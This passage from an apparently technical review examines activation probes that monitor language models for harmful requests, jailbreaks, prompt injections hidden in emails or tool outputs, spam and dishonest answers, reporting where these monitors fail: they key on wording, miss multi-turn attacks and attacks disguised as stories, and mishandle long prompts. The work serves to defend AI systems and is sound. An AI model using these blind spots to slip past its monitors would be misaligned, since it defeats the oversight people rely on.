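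### Whether positives alone would avoid the problem

A one-class detector can't be misled by badly chosen negatives, but it also learns whatever its positives share. Suppose a feature is 1 when a photograph shows grass and 0 when it doesn't. If 90% of the horse photographs show grass, the feature has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so a horse on a beach is 3 standard deviations from the mean on this feature alone. If 99% show grass, the horse on the beach is about 10 standard deviations away. Its Mahalanobis distance therefore grows as more of the horse photographs show grass.

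The two kinds of detector therefore make different mistakes. A linear probe for horses adds up evidence, so it may accept an empty pasture because plenty of grass compensates for the missing horse. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance adds up departures from the average. It may reject the empty pasture because the horse is missing, but it may also reject a horse on a beach. With thousands of dimensions, the missing horse may add too little to the distance to stand out from irrelevant variation.

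Photographs of horses in unusual places would help both detectors. Adding photographs of empty pastures to the negatives would also help the contrastive probe, and an existing probe's false positives are a convenient source of such images. A one-class detector can't use negatives, and photographs of horses on grass don't indicate that the grass is irrelevant.

### Five hundred concepts in language models

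*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared concept detectors on a much larger scale, using 500 concepts and two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from machine-written descriptions of features in sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on these models.

Each concept had 72 positive and 72 negative training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives by working the concept into its answers to instructions. All concepts shared the same negatives, which were the Gemma model's ordinary answers to a mixture of instructions about text, code and mathematics. The test also included hard negatives, which were absent from the training set. In a hard negative, a word related to the concept has another meaning. For a concept about river banks, for example, a hard negative might discuss a savings bank.

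The table gives the average AUROC over two layers of each model.

| Detector | Labelled examples used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Positives and negatives | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Positives and negatives | 0.940 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its performance | Positives and negatives, only to choose the feature | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | Positives and negatives | 0.914 |
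| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | None | 0.695 |
| First principal component | Positives only | 0.652 |

The last row is a poor test of detectors built from positives alone. The first principal component tends to miss what the positives share, because shared features hardly vary among them. The detector also scored activations by their position along this direction, not by their closeness to the positives. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they computed the component from positives and negatives together, so the method did badly because it ignores labels. The benchmark doesn't include Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours, so it doesn't show how well an ordinary one-class detector would do.

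The two autoencoder rows show more clearly what labelled examples contribute. Both use features from the same autoencoders, but choosing the feature with the highest AUROC on the 144 training examples, rather than by its description, raised the test AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoders usually contained a useful feature, but it often couldn't be identified from its description. Wu and colleagues attribute the low score partly to the quality of the descriptions.

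All the detectors trained with labels could also do fairly well by recognising which model wrote a text, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the negatives other than the hard ones. The hard negatives limit this advantage, since GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. Still, an AUROC of 0.914 from word counts suggests that many of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary, or that other features of the generated texts distinguished positives from negatives.

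Detection was much harder when the concept was rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives to each concept's test set, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference of means and from 0.77 to 0.16 for the principal component.

The difference-of-means detectors in this benchmark are shared-background detectors because every concept uses the same negatives. Adding a concept therefore takes only 72 new positives. Wu and colleagues extended the method to 16,000 concepts, and generating the examples cost less than one US cent per concept.

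### A few positives and many negatives

An operator looking for rare misbehaviour may not have 72 positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether using many negatives can make up for having few positives. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect spam in emails and on Llama-3.3-70B to detect dishonest answers. One set of probes used equal numbers of positives and negatives, and another used the same positives with 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty.

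The table shows how results changed when the probes used the larger set of negatives. Recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate. The text messages come from a separate spam dataset that the email probes were not trained on.

| Test | Number of positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
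| Dishonesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The covariance formula for difference of means, *Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋*, helps explain both the gain and its limit. With five positives, five negatives and equal spread in both classes, the two terms contribute equally. Using 1,750 negatives almost eliminates the second term and so about halves the total variance, as doubling both groups would. With 100 positives, the balanced probe is already fairly accurate, so halving its variance matters less.

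The larger set of negatives did not reliably help on text messages. Thousands of ordinary emails give a precise estimate of what ordinary emails look like, but little information about ordinary text messages. The extra precision may even make the boundary more specific to email.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o-mini to write more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as collecting twice as many real ones. Increasing the number of positives 10 or 20 times made results worse, and they suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated messages.

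These averages cover the five types of probe with the highest AUROC, and an operator with three positives would have trouble identifying those types. The tests also use the same kind of misbehaviour as the training data. In Ruff and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an ordinary classifier trained with about 50 anomalies of one kind barely beat chance when the test included eight other kinds. A few positives may therefore be enough to detect more misbehaviour of the same kind, but they may be much less useful for detecting a new kind.

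### Malicious prompts from new sources

Researchers often train safety probes on one dataset of harmful requests and another of harmless ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes for seven language models. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were above 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two new collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

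The same probes also flagged 5% to 21% of harmless prompts from Dolly, another dataset they had not trained on. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5.8% of these prompts and only 7.5% of the harmful ones in HarmBench, barely better than chance. A badly placed threshold can produce low recall even when a probe ranks prompts well, but moving this probe's threshold would probably not have helped much.

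Wang and colleagues then examined what the probes had learned. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless but keep the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original harmful requests flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions, but only 0% to 17% after GPT-4o rephrased them. The probes therefore responded strongly to how a request was worded.

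The probes also responded to particular words. Their false positive rate was 40% to 80% on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar datasets, so a probe could do well on them without representing harm.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. The experiments support this for the probes they trained, but those probes had little opportunity to learn anything else. If harmful and harmless requests are typically worded differently, a probe can separate the training sets equally well by wording or by harm. The altered requests would make good matched negatives because they keep the wording and remove the harm. Training on them would test whether the failure comes from probes in general or from the contrast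 used to train these ones.

When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, three of the language models classified at least 96% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly and made almost no mistakes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and Dolly. This suggests that the networks can compute the distinction. It doesn't establish that the distinction was already available in the activations the probes read, because asking the question also changes what the network computes.

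### Holding out whole datasets

Training on more datasets should make it harder for a probe to rely on any one dataset's wording. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and several kinds of harmless text. After merging two closely related datasets, Fomin held out each of the resulting 17 in turn, trained a probe on the other 16 and tested it on the one left out.

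Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a rough comparison on three datasets that were absent from training.

| Training data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions (Wang and colleagues) | 15% | 8% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval (Wang and colleagues) | 42% | 29% | 14% |
| The other 16 datasets (Fomin) | 91% | 43% | 0.4% |

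The probes in the last row did better on all three. The two studies differ in other details of training, so the variety of data may not explain all of the difference. Some of the success on AdvBench depended on training on a similar dataset. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the two combined fell from 71% to 45%.

Even with 16 training datasets, the probes did much worse on new datasets than on familiar ones. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. With whole datasets held out, the AUROC was 0.912. The drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points on the four language models that Fomin compared. Part of this drop may come from pooling the results, because a different probe scores each held-out dataset, and scores from different probes aren't perfectly comparable.

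Accuracy on individual datasets avoids this problem, though it still depends on the threshold.

| Dataset | Accuracy with other examples from the dataset in training | Accuracy with the whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (half attacks, half harmless) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (30% attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

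The probe flagged about 17% of the ordinary Enron emails after training without them. Most of the other emails in the collection contain hidden attacks, so the probe may have learned to treat emails as suspicious. A monitor fitted to safe data would have a similar problem if those data contained no emails.

A separate classifier, using the same kind of activation as the probes, identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so for those the source alone determines the label. But probe accuracy also fell sharply on some mixed datasets, such as Jayavibhav, so the one-sided datasets can't fully explain the drop.

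Fomin tried to remove the shortcut by deleting the 16 directions that best identified the datasets. Accuracy on one collection of email attacks rose by 21 points, but accuracy on attacks hidden in tool outputs fell by 34, and overall accuracy fell by 1.75. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some information that identifies the dataset evidently also helps to detect attacks, such as the presence of tool output, which is a real reason for suspicion. Six other remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

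Comparing Mahalanobis distances to the class means, instead of drawing a flat boundary, did not solve the problem either. This method was 5.8 points less accurate than logistic regression on held-out datasets. Because it uses both malicious and harmless examples, the result provides little evidence about detectors fitted to one class.

Results also varied unpredictably between language models. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 99% of one set of attacks in tool outputs, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. An operator who changes the underlying model therefore has to repeat the held-out tests, even if the training data stay the same.

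### Probes in production

Google's probes for Gemini had to handle several changes in input at once. Kramár and colleagues used training data that included ordinary traffic, short requests for help with cyberattacks, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and hard negatives from cybersecurity, such as a request to explain how a past data breach happened. The training data for the main comparison contained no very long prompts, although some test sets consisted of them. The researchers set thresholds using validation data that differed from both the training and the test data.

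Long prompts revealed a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. The table compares several ways to combine token scores. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Attention, with each part's highest-scoring token | 8% | 0% | 44% |
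| Attention, with the highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Taking the highest token score prevents harmless text from diluting an attack, but the chance of a false alarm grows with prompt length, and the ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A ten-token window reduces this risk because one extreme token has less influence on the score.

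Training on long prompts solved most of the problem without changing how the probe combined tokens, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The window method worked almost as well at the original cost. In this case, an operator could make up for missing training data by anticipating how the inputs would change and designing the probe accordingly, which is harder to do when the change is in the content of an attack.

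For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that used the window method, but its results were uneven. It flagged only 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of the short hard negatives and 11% of the harmless conversations about security. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories.

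A detector that uses more compute can check some of the probe's decisions. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's answer when its score was clearly high or low, and sent the rest of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge directly. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini, the combination had a lower weighted error rate than either detector alone, although the uncertainty was large.

This arrangement depends on the probe being uncertain when it is wrong. A contrastive probe can be confidently wrong about an unseen class, as the dog-versus-car probe is about horses. If a new kind of attack gets a clearly low score, Gemini 2.5 Flash never receives it. A system could also forward prompts that are far from all the training examples, whatever their score. That would catch some confident mistakes, but only for attacks with unusual activations, and it would send more harmless prompts for a second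 check.
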